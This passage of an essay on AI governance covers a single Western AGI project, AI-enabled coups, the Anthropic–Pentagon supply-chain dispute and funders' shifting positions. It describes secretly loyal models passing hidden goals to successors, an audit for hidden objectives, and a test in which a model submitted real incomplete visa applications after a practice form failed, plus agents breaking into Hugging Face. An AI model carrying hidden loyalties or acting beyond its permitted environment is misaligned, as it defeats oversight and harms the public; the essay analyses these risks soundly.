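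Merging the labs would also make the project faster. Three equal labs that pooled their computing power would have three times as much as each had alone. At the growth rate in Gan's model, each lab would otherwise have needed nine and a half months to reach that level. Public money could add more computing power. China might respond with a larger project of its own.

Protection against theft is another reason to centralise. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their weights without government help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies have an independent 20% chance of success at each of three labs. Their chance of succeeding at least once is 49%, so a single project is safer if its own chance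 of theft is below 49%.

The risk from theft might be higher with a national project, because it would attract more spies and one theft would give them the combined work of every lab. Soviet agents obtained bomb designs from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Governments can also protect companies without merging them. NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that Trump signed on June 5, 2026, directs officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on guarding frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

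Security measures that keep spies out of an AI project also exclude independent critics. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its defences and publish what they found, but in a classified project, reviewers would need security clearances and permission to publish. Without such critics, known dangers can go unrepaired, as happened in the Soviet nuclear industry. Its engineers knew before 1986 that lowering the control rods into a reactor of the Chernobyl type could briefly raise its power. The operators' instructions did not mention this, and there was no free press or strong independent regulator to insist on a repair.

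If a single project did all of a country's frontier AI work, its head could halt that work with one order, while a regulator overseeing several companies would have to check each one and perhaps defeat them in court. But one order could also remove a precaution everywhere. Having several labs creates more opportunities for a careless one to cause a disaster, but it also means researchers use different safety methods and can notice each other's mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on whether early mistakes are small enough to learn from.

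Finally, officials may understand the danger less well than developers do, or care less about it. Many of the people who know frontier systems best work for companies, and some would refuse to join a military project. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada bomb tests that the fallout was not dangerous, and in 1990 Congress agreed to compensate many who had developed cancer. But a public project has no investors to satisfy. Jones's figures imply that a company bears only a tiny part of what the public would lose in a catastrophe. An elected government at least answers to voters, who would bear much of the rest.

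### How to run such a project, and whether to have one

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already centralised AI development and that AGI will probably be extremely dangerous if people build it carelessly. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she asks how to make the project safer. Her first priority is for the project to keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people. If the evidence suggests that it can't control them in time, it should be willing to give up the race.

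She proposes seven safety features. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, and each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Developers' own safety plans have used factors of two to six. For emergencies, she suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint.

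Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a safety case before each new stage. A board of technical experts, with legal powers granted by Congress, could block the training of a new model. The people who estimated the risk would be separate from those responsible for reducing it. A division would follow foreign AI projects and prepare for crises, including theft of the model and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also limit how much of its own research AI may take over, and would study how to verify international agreements.

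These measures would restore some of the criticism that secrecy removes. They would also slow the project, so a government that had centralised to win would be tempted to drop them. The board is the most important check, but it would be weak if the president could dismiss its members or appoint only people who wanted to go faster.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, takes a position on whether the United States and its allies should have one project or several that governments could still regulate. Davidson and Hadshar are unsure whether merging the projects would reduce racing or theft overall.

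Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor, would work more closely with the government, and could decide how much of its technology everyone else received. They tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake, and would rather people improve the design of both arrangements than campaign for a merger.

Their conclusion depends on how much caution and security governments could achieve by regulating several companies. Someone who expects such regulation to fail, or who thinks loss of control is much more likely than dictatorship, could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project.

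### Ruling without soldiers and officials

In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow. They had tanks in the streets, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the protection such refusals provide in three ways.

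The first begins with a government openly replacing soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that follow the orders of whoever is in charge. Each replacement may save money or lives, and the country may never appear to be in danger along the way. But once machines do enough of the work, the leader can cancel an election or arrest opponents without relying on people who might refuse.

Secret loyalties are harder to notice, because someone at an AI developer can train a model to behave normally while it serves one person's interests. If the developer uses that model to help build the next one, the loyalty can pass to its successors, including those that run weapons or government offices, and the person who planted it might need very few accomplices.

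A small group could also gain exclusive use of AI systems far better than anyone else's. Thousands or millions of copies of them could plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons for the group, while its opponents had only human advisers and weaker AI. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that held the important sites while the rest of the army stayed out, so a plot would not have to overpower a whole army.

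AI would also make plots easier to hide, because fewer people would need to know about them. If each person who knew about a plot had an independent 1% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), a plot that needed 300 people would have about a 5% chance of staying secret, and one that needed ten would have about a 90% chance.

None of this is possible yet, because armies and governments still depend on people for most of their work, and today's AI agents make too many mistakes to run a country. The danger would grow as AI took over more jobs and did them more reliably. A dictatorship built this way might last much longer than earlier ones, many of which ended when generals or senior officials abandoned the ruler.

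### Company leaders and heads of government

A company has no army, and the police can arrest its chief executive. To seize power, its leaders would have to gain control of other people's weapons, and their best method would probably be to build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. A head of government already lawfully commands soldiers and police, and would mainly have to remove the people who might disobey. But voters, courts and a legislature can check a government, while a founder with a majority of a company's voting shares answers to very few people.

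A merged project would put the most capable AI and the armed forces under one leadership. Several companies can check each other and the government, but each is also another place where someone could attempt a coup.

The safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose apply to both. Developers would train models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone, including the developers' own executives, take power illegally. Outside experts would look for secret loyalties in the models, and companies would protect training from tampering by insiders. Several bodies would have access to the strongest models, so that no single group had exclusive use of them. Governments would buy from more than one company and forbid military systems that are loyal to an individual.

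Audits can uncover some hidden goals in AI models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Auditors therefore need deep access, and a loyalty planted by experts who expected an audit would be harder to find. Giving more people access to strong models also increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse them.

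### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over a related safeguard, limits on what the military may do with a model. The Department of Defense had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

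The Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On February 26 Amodei wrote that the Department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of Claude's safeguards. He said no American company had received the "supply chain risk" label before. He called the second and third threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

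The government acted the next day. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from all business with it, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the letter Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department.

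Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the Department had relied on two separate laws, as the company explains in a court brief (Anthropic, 2026). The courts reached opposite results.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Decisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in California | Blocked the designation temporarily in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
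| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it, 2–1, on September 25 |

In California, the judge called the government's evidence "slim". The law required a hostile motive and she found none, so the designation did not meet the law's requirements. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

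The appeals court held that the second law, FASCSA, did not require malicious intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, like the first law, required malicious intent.

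Anthropic then asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, telling the court that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court changes the ruling, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain despite Anthropic's victory in California.

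Each side had a reasonable fear about the other's power. A developer that could secretly change a military model could plant the kind of loyalty that Forethought describes. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic's two limits addressed uses that would make a coup easier, because a government that can watch everyone and fight with machines needs far fewer willing people.

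The ruling makes it harder to maintain one safeguard against coups, which is that models refuse unlawful orders. This safeguard requires accepting that models will sometimes refuse, and the court has allowed the government to treat refusals as a security risk. The refusals in this case concerned researchers' questions, and Anthropic later resolved the problems. But a developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to make its models more obedient.

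The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes a clause that restricts suppliers from changing or cutting off AI services without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University relays a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links this clause to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also orders a new version of the military's directive on autonomous weapons, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Soldiers must respect it too, but they must also disobey clearly unlawful orders. Whether the new directive helps prevent a coup depends on whether it gives AI systems the same duty to disobey.

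A single company's terms of use offer limited protection. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* points out that the March injunction left the Department free to hire other contractors. A competitor may accept the terms that Anthropic refused. Congress could instead prohibit the two uses by law, which would bind the Department whichever model it bought.

### The Super Intelligence Force

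On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

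The task force's first case involved Anthropic. During a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm.

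The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day work period (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Michael was assigned to design a system for labs to warn the government of incidents. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day, three federal agencies published nonbinding advice for companies on preparing for incidents.

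Clayton has said that developers are responsible if their products hack into websites, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting. For now, no new law supports its demand for immediate disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan, who is rewriting the federal safety bill, objected that the initiative lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

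The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the memorandum founding the department's task force concentrates on foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI. This focus is more relevant to stolen models and deliberate attacks than to a developer losing control of its own system.

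The most concrete result so far came on December 3, when the task force met companies that had signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have a committee of each company's board meet by January 31 to review compliance. The accord previously had no such deadlines, and it still has no penalties.

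The design of the planned reporting system may discourage companies from reporting misbehaving models. The reports would go to Michael, who works for the Department, one of the labs' largest potential customers. He has publicly defended Anthropic's exclusion (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*), so companies may fear that the Department will use a report as grounds for excluding the company that made it. American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them.

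## How funders and advocates have changed their positions

Since 2021, many of the people who fund and lead work on AI risk have changed their view of how far to rely on governments. Most now want more state action than they once did. Vitalik Buterin, whose money helped pay for part of that shift, objects to it.

| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Date of change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
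| Future of Life Institute | Research grants and education, with a little policy work | A pause, a ban on superintelligence and public campaigns for regulation | 2023 to 2026 | AI is advancing fast, and large companies lobby heavily |
| Vitalik Buterin | Gave the institute money for a broad programme on existential risks | Rejects its political methods and funds defensive technology | March 2026 | Big campaigns can backfire or end in authoritarian measures |
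| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Grants for research and training | Policy proposals and grants as well | Mostly 2019 to 2023 | Faster AI progress made the danger urgent |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Technical research on safe AI | An international halt | January 2024 | Research was too slow, and officials had become more receptive |
| OpenAI | Licences for powerful models | No government approval before release | May 2025 | Approval would cost the United States its lead |
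| OpenAI | No government approval before release | Mandatory national rules | June to September 2026 | One national standard is better than many state laws |
| Anthropic | A promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind | No pause without a significant lead | February 2026 | Stopping alone would leave less careful developers in front |
| Anthropic | No pause without a significant lead | A slower pace for the whole industry | September 2026 | AI has begun to speed up its own development |

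People who change their minds usually cite new evidence, but political opportunity or their own interests may have mattered as much. Dates and financial accounts sometimes help show which of these influenced them.

### Buterin's gift

In 2021 the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent half of their tokens to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, without asking him, so that they could use his name in their marketing. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*, describes how Buterin hurried to get rid of them before the bubble burst. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell, which recommends effective charities. He then divided the remaining tokens equally between CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort for India, and the Future of Life Institute, which later published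 the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

The institute had shown him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and to help people find out what is true. He expected the institute to get $10–25 million for its tokens, because there were few buyers and a large sale would push the price down. It got roughly $500 million.

Other accounts put the gift at $665.8 million. That figure appears to come from the institute's 2021 tax return, which, according to the charity data site Intellispect, reported non-cash gifts of $665,882,523. A charity normally records such a gift at its value on the day it arrives. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* shows that the institute then lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year, presumably because the price of SHIB fell as the institute sold its tokens. Subtracting the loss leaves about $542 million, close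 to Buterin's rough figure. The two figures may differ because some of the non-cash gifts came from other donors or because the institute had not sold every token by the end of December.

The gift let the Future of Life Institute attempt more than it could in 2020, when it spent only $469,000. In 2022 the institute granted $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on investments, and its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. It still pays for most of its work from an endowment, so other organisations presumably hold part of the gift for its use.

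### From research grants to a national campaign

Buterin says the institute later made political and cultural action its main method. In 2021 it already listed policy advocacy among its activities, employed a director of US and international policy, and gave $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. But that grant was less than 1% of the $13.4 million it gave to organisations that year.

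The Future of Life Institute took a much larger step with its pause letter of March 2023. It now supports a pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium on superintelligence, according to its *Our Position on AI*. On February 9, 2026, it began a campaign called Protect What's Human to win public support for regulation. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reports a budget of up to $8 million and a planned start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

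The institute's accounts show the same growth. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists $46.2 million in spending for 2025, including $5.8 million on media and outreach. An earlier version of the page lists $17 million for 2024, including about $1.9 million (11%) on media and outreach. Political work is still a smaller part of the budget than Malwa suggests when he writes that the institute is putting hundreds of millions of dollars to uses that trouble Buterin. The largest item in 2025 was $26.7 million in grants to other charities, though some of those charities may campaign too.

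Buterin says the institute explained the change by telling him that AGI was approaching quickly and that the institute had to act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. A political group backed by OpenAI's president and other investors did raise $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone.

Its campaign also has to appeal to people who worry about things other than existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. In March 2026 the institute promoted the Pro-Human declaration, a set of shared principles whose endorsers included Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that 83% of Americans polled agreed that humanity must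 remain in control of AI, and 77% agreed that companies must not use AI to exploit children.

A coalition this broad can put pressure on legislators. But it is easy to agree that people should stay in control, and the pollsters did not ask voters whether they would accept slower medical progress or higher prices in return. Legislators could also satisfy much of the coalition with a law on chatbots for children that did nothing about frontier training and did not reduce the danger that led the institute into politics.

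### Why Buterin objects

Buterin raised his concerns with the institute several times before publishing them on X on March 13, 2026. He fears that well-funded political campaigns will provoke a backlash or "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile" (quoted in Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*).

Buterin's main example is the institute's work on biological risks, which he says has concentrated on making AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. Users can often trick a model into answering or retrain it to stop refusing. Buterin expects people who rely on refusals to respond to each failure by asking for more control. They might first try to ban open-source AI and then help one trusted company dominate the world. He thinks such a plan would make everyone else an enemy.

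Buterin is right that refusals are a weak barrier in models that anyone can download, because one person can remove them and share the modified model. Checks on customers' orders at DNA-synthesis companies are harder to get around, since an attacker needs the physical material as well as the instructions. Even imperfect checks would stop some attackers. The weakness of refusals is therefore a reason to add other defences, and someone could accept Buterin's example and still support rules for laboratories.

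Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, partly agrees with Buterin. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he calls built-in safeguards woefully inadequate for advanced AI. He writes that they may make it harder for criminals to get help, but they don't stop a company from gaining power through permitted sales of its product, and governments will obtain the systems for surveillance and war. He also thinks releasing very powerful AI openly would be even worse than relying on safeguards. Buterin's worry about open-source AI is therefore reasonable.

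His worry about one dominant company applies less well to the institute. Like Katzke and Futerman, Aguirre expects rivals to attack any project that comes close to building AI this powerful. He also doubts that regulation could prevent all the harms he describes. He wants governments involved mainly because he thinks only they can peacefully stop a race between companies, and only agreements between them can stop a race between countries. The institute also opposes extreme concentrations of power, including by governments that use AI for surveillance and control.

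Buterin also raises an objection that applies even if the institute has good intentions. When governments restrict a dangerous technology, they tend to exempt their own security agencies, which may be among its most dangerous users. He cites leaks from government laboratories as an example. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A moratorium with such an exemption would stop companies but leave room for secret state projects, unless other countries could inspect them.

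Buterin instead funds defensive technology, meaning tools that make society harder to attack. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that his recent commitments include about $40 million for secure hardware and systems that could improve privacy and cybersecurity. These tools don't require a treaty or give officials new powers. Stronger security would protect people from both criminals and an AI agent that had escaped from its developer. But it would not slow an AI race, and developers could build more capable systems faster than engineers replaced the world's vulnerable computers.

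Buterin is open to some state action. In a January 2025 essay, he considered a plan for governments to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if a crisis required it, though he favoured trying liability first. Industrial AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running, and nobody could authorise one device without authorising all the others. The plan would need extensive international cooperation, but its design gives no government a way to exempt its own chips. This addresses his complaint about security agencies more directly than defensive technology does.

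The institute did not immediately respond to CoinDesk, the news site that published Malwa's article. On its finances page, it describes the 2021 gift as unconditional and says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The earlier version of the page included both statements, so they were not written in response to his post. They show that the institute was free to change its plans, which Buterin does not dispute, but they don't show whether the new plans will work.

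He praised two of its recent efforts, research on how to prevent AI from concentrating power and the Pro-Human declaration, which he said united conservatives, progressives and libertarians. The declaration is itself political, so he objects more to campaigns for particular controls than to politics in general.

### Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It advises donors on grants, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its early AI grants paid mostly for technical research and training researchers. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to start a centre for safe AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and it later funded doctoral students. It also tried to influence OpenAI from the inside, through a $30 million grant in 2017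 that gave Open Philanthropy's leader a seat on the company's board.

Open Philanthropy moved into policy in stages. In 2019 it gave $55 million to help start a Georgetown University centre that advises the US government on technology and security. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants, published twelve tentative ideas for US policy. He suggested that the government track advanced chips, license large computing clusters and frontier models, require developers to report incidents, and create a way to shut down dangerous training runs quickly. He said these were his own views and needed much more work.

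Some of the milder ideas, such as incident reporting, have since become law in a few states, but licensing has not.

In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, from Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), Tuna says that for years she cared most about global health and did not fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind because she watched AI progress accelerate year after year and trusted the colleagues who knew the subject best, not because of any single argument. Coefficient Giving now funds tests for dangerous AI abilities, journalism about AI, technical and policy safeguards, and training for people to work on AI in government and elsewhere.

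Her account explains why she now gives AI more weight, but not why the organisation added policy to research, since it could also have responded to closer danger by expanding its technical research. Muehlhauser published his ideas five months after ChatGPT launched, when American officials had begun asking for advice on AI, so the change may be due as much to a new audience as to new evidence.

Politics also limited which policy groups could get money. Soon after the 2024 election, Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. They said the boundary was fuzzy and might move. Good Ventures still supported many groups that worked with Republicans, and the staff recommended conservative projects to other donors. The staff said they had millions of dollars available and had searched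 for years, and that the main obstacle was a lack of promising projects.

Critics replied that the limit itself could cause a shortage of projects. Someone who wants to start a conservative group on AI risk may never apply if the field's largest donor seems unwilling to fund it. Other donors also turned down most of the grants that Open Philanthropy referred to them. One critic said that 95% of the money came from Good Ventures, but the staff rejected that figure.

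The limit mattered more once Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, because advocates with few conservative allies had little chance of passing a federal law. Funding from other sources has grown since then. Tuna says Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, though this total covers all its causes. The staff did not explain Good Ventures' decision in detail. Its donors may not have wanted to pay for politics they disagreed with, or they may have feared for their reputation, but nothing they have published shows which.

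### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to build advanced AI as soon as possible. He soon decided that advanced AI would be dangerous unless its designers knew how to make it safe, and MIRI spent most of the next two decades on the mathematics of making it safe. In December 2020, MIRI told supporters that its main recent research effort had largely failed.

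In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy first, with a new main goal of an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understand such systems far better. MIRI said that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and officials had taken the danger more seriously after ChatGPT than it had expected. The proposal for a ceiling on training that Barnett describes came out of this change.

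The slow pace of safety research is evidence about AI, whereas the interest from officials is a political reason. The political reason seems to have decided the timing, since MIRI had acknowledged its own failure two years before ChatGPT but could still think until 2023 that governments would ignore it. Self-interest is a weaker explanation, although MIRI did need a new purpose once its research had stalled. The change was hard on some of its staff, and a team working on the mathematical theory of AI agents left in 2024.

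Readers of the update disagreed about whether the public would accept a halt. One thought that a moratorium on AGI would still allow great progress on ageing and other problems. Another replied that such progress would take many decades without AI, and that it would be hard to persuade people who wanted to benefit from it in their lifetime to accept a halt. Barnett's version would let people keep using existing AI systems, which partly answers this objection, but how much they would give up depends on how much more useful the next systems would be.

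Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a board member of the Future of Life Institute, may have lost some faith in companies, but his case is less clear. He invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, perhaps because he trusted careful companies, but the investments don't show that he ever thought their promises would be enough. In 2023 he signed the pause letter, which asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused to stop. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November and then had to take him back, Tallinn said the world should not rely on voluntary governance of this kind.

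### OpenAI

In May 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI models above some level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke safety rules. The same month he and two colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In private OpenAI had been less enthusiastic about rules for its existing products. Documents that Time published in June 2023 showed that in 2022 the company had argued to EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

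The two positions can be consistent, because Altman wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for those already on sale. A company with that view would still benefit if the strict rules never applied to its current products.

By May 2025 he opposed a central part of his earlier plan. He told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI had already asked the White House to protect it from state laws, and later that year it was hiring lobbyists to resist new rules in California, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*.

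Nothing had shown since 2023 that advanced AI was safer than Altman thought then, but other circumstances had changed. DeepSeek had released a strong Chinese model in January 2025, which gave Altman a reason to worry about delay. President Trump had returned to office promising to remove restrictions on AI. OpenAI had become a much larger business, with more to lose from a slow approval process. Each of these changes would have pushed Altman toward his new position, and it is unclear from his testimony how much each one mattered.

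The next change began in June 2026 with OpenAI's plan for a national system centred on CAISI. That month the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) summarised the company's position as support for regulation only at the federal level. On September 9 Reuters reported that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety rules. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July may have made the company more insistent, but the June plan came before it.

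State laws better explain the timing. California's was already in force, New York's was coming, and OpenAI's plan would have stopped the states from going further. The company has not returned to its 2023 position, when it supported a licensing agency that could refuse to let a developer proceed. The state laws OpenAI wanted to copy give no official that power.

### Anthropic

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. Under a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

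Gan's model of racing labs only partly supports this argument, because in his main case one lab's restraint still lowers the risk, though by much less than a common rule would. But Gan assumes that the labs are equally careful. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, giving up its place at the front has a downside that his model leaves out. Most developers probably believe they are more careful than their rivals, which makes the saviour premium dangerous.

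The change also suited Anthropic's business. A promise to stop restricts a company much more when the dangerous models are its next product than when they are years away. Anthropic was also under political pressure in February 2026. The Pentagon was threatening to cut it off, though that dispute concerned military uses of its models, not the speed of development. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". No public document shows whether either pressure affected the new policy.

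In September Amodei called for industry-wide restraint, giving as one reason that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed only to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

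The essay and the February policy are consistent, because someone who thinks it is pointless to stop alone has a good reason to ask for a rule that covers everyone. Both documents also serve the same interest, since a company can keep its position if everyone slows down together. Sacks's accusation of capture is hard to test because a company that sincerely feared its rivals' carelessness would make much the same proposals as one that wanted to slow them down.

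Anthropic's later conduct is more informative than its essay. In November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company postponed training its next model while competitors were free to continue. The delay was short, but under its weaker policy Anthropic did something close to what the stronger one was meant to guarantee.

Some of the pressure came from inside AI companies, where employees asked for a slower pace in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees often own shares in these companies, so they could lose money if slower development made investors less optimistic. That makes their appeal harder to explain by self-interest than a chief executive's. They could still be wrong about which rules would work, because their knowledge of AI models doesn't tell them how regulators will behave.

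### Evidence, politics and self-interest

The pause letter, Muehlhauser's ideas, Altman's call for licences and MIRI's new strategy were all moves towards state action, and all appeared within 14 months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They came from a charity with a large endowment, a grantmaker, a company with a product to sell and a small research institute. These organisations had very different interests, so a common cause is more likely than each deciding separately that the change would benefit it.

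But ChatGPT showed researchers how fast AI was improving and made politicians want to hear about it at the same time, so the dates don't distinguish the two effects. Of the four, only MIRI clearly reported both.

The companies' later reversals are easier to connect to politics and interests, because the technology kept improving while their positions moved in both directions. White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, sees the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic as one between competitors, each seeking rules that favour it. Their record partly supports this view. OpenAI has most often asked for rules that replace stricter ones, and Anthropic markets itself as the responsible choice, so strict rules help it promote its product. Her view explains less well why Anthropic backed laws that would also bind it, or why it delayed its own training.

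Buterin had access to the same evidence about AI as the institute but drew the opposite conclusion about campaigning. He already took extinction seriously when he made his gift. He and the institute disagree about how governments will behave once they have new powers, and faster AI progress provides little new evidence about that. His background may also matter. Ethereum's supporters have long distrusted systems that depend on a central authority, and his years of building alternatives could make him quicker to notice the dangers of state control, or slower to notice what it can prevent.

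## What political influence costs in independence

Buterin worried about what campaigners might do with political power, but they may also give up some independence to get it. A group that wants to shape state policy needs things from others, such as a donor's money, a desk in a senator's office, a company's permission to test a model or a party's votes. Whoever supplies these things can withdraw them, so the group may start to avoid anything that would lose their support.

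| Route to influence | Who depends on whom | What someone could withhold | Sign of lost independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign money | Advocates on donors, politicians on advocates | The next donation | A group ignores in its main donor what it criticises in others |
| Staff placed in government | Legislators on outside experts, experts on whoever pays them | Salaries and later jobs | Staff draft rules that help their funder, or hide who pays them |
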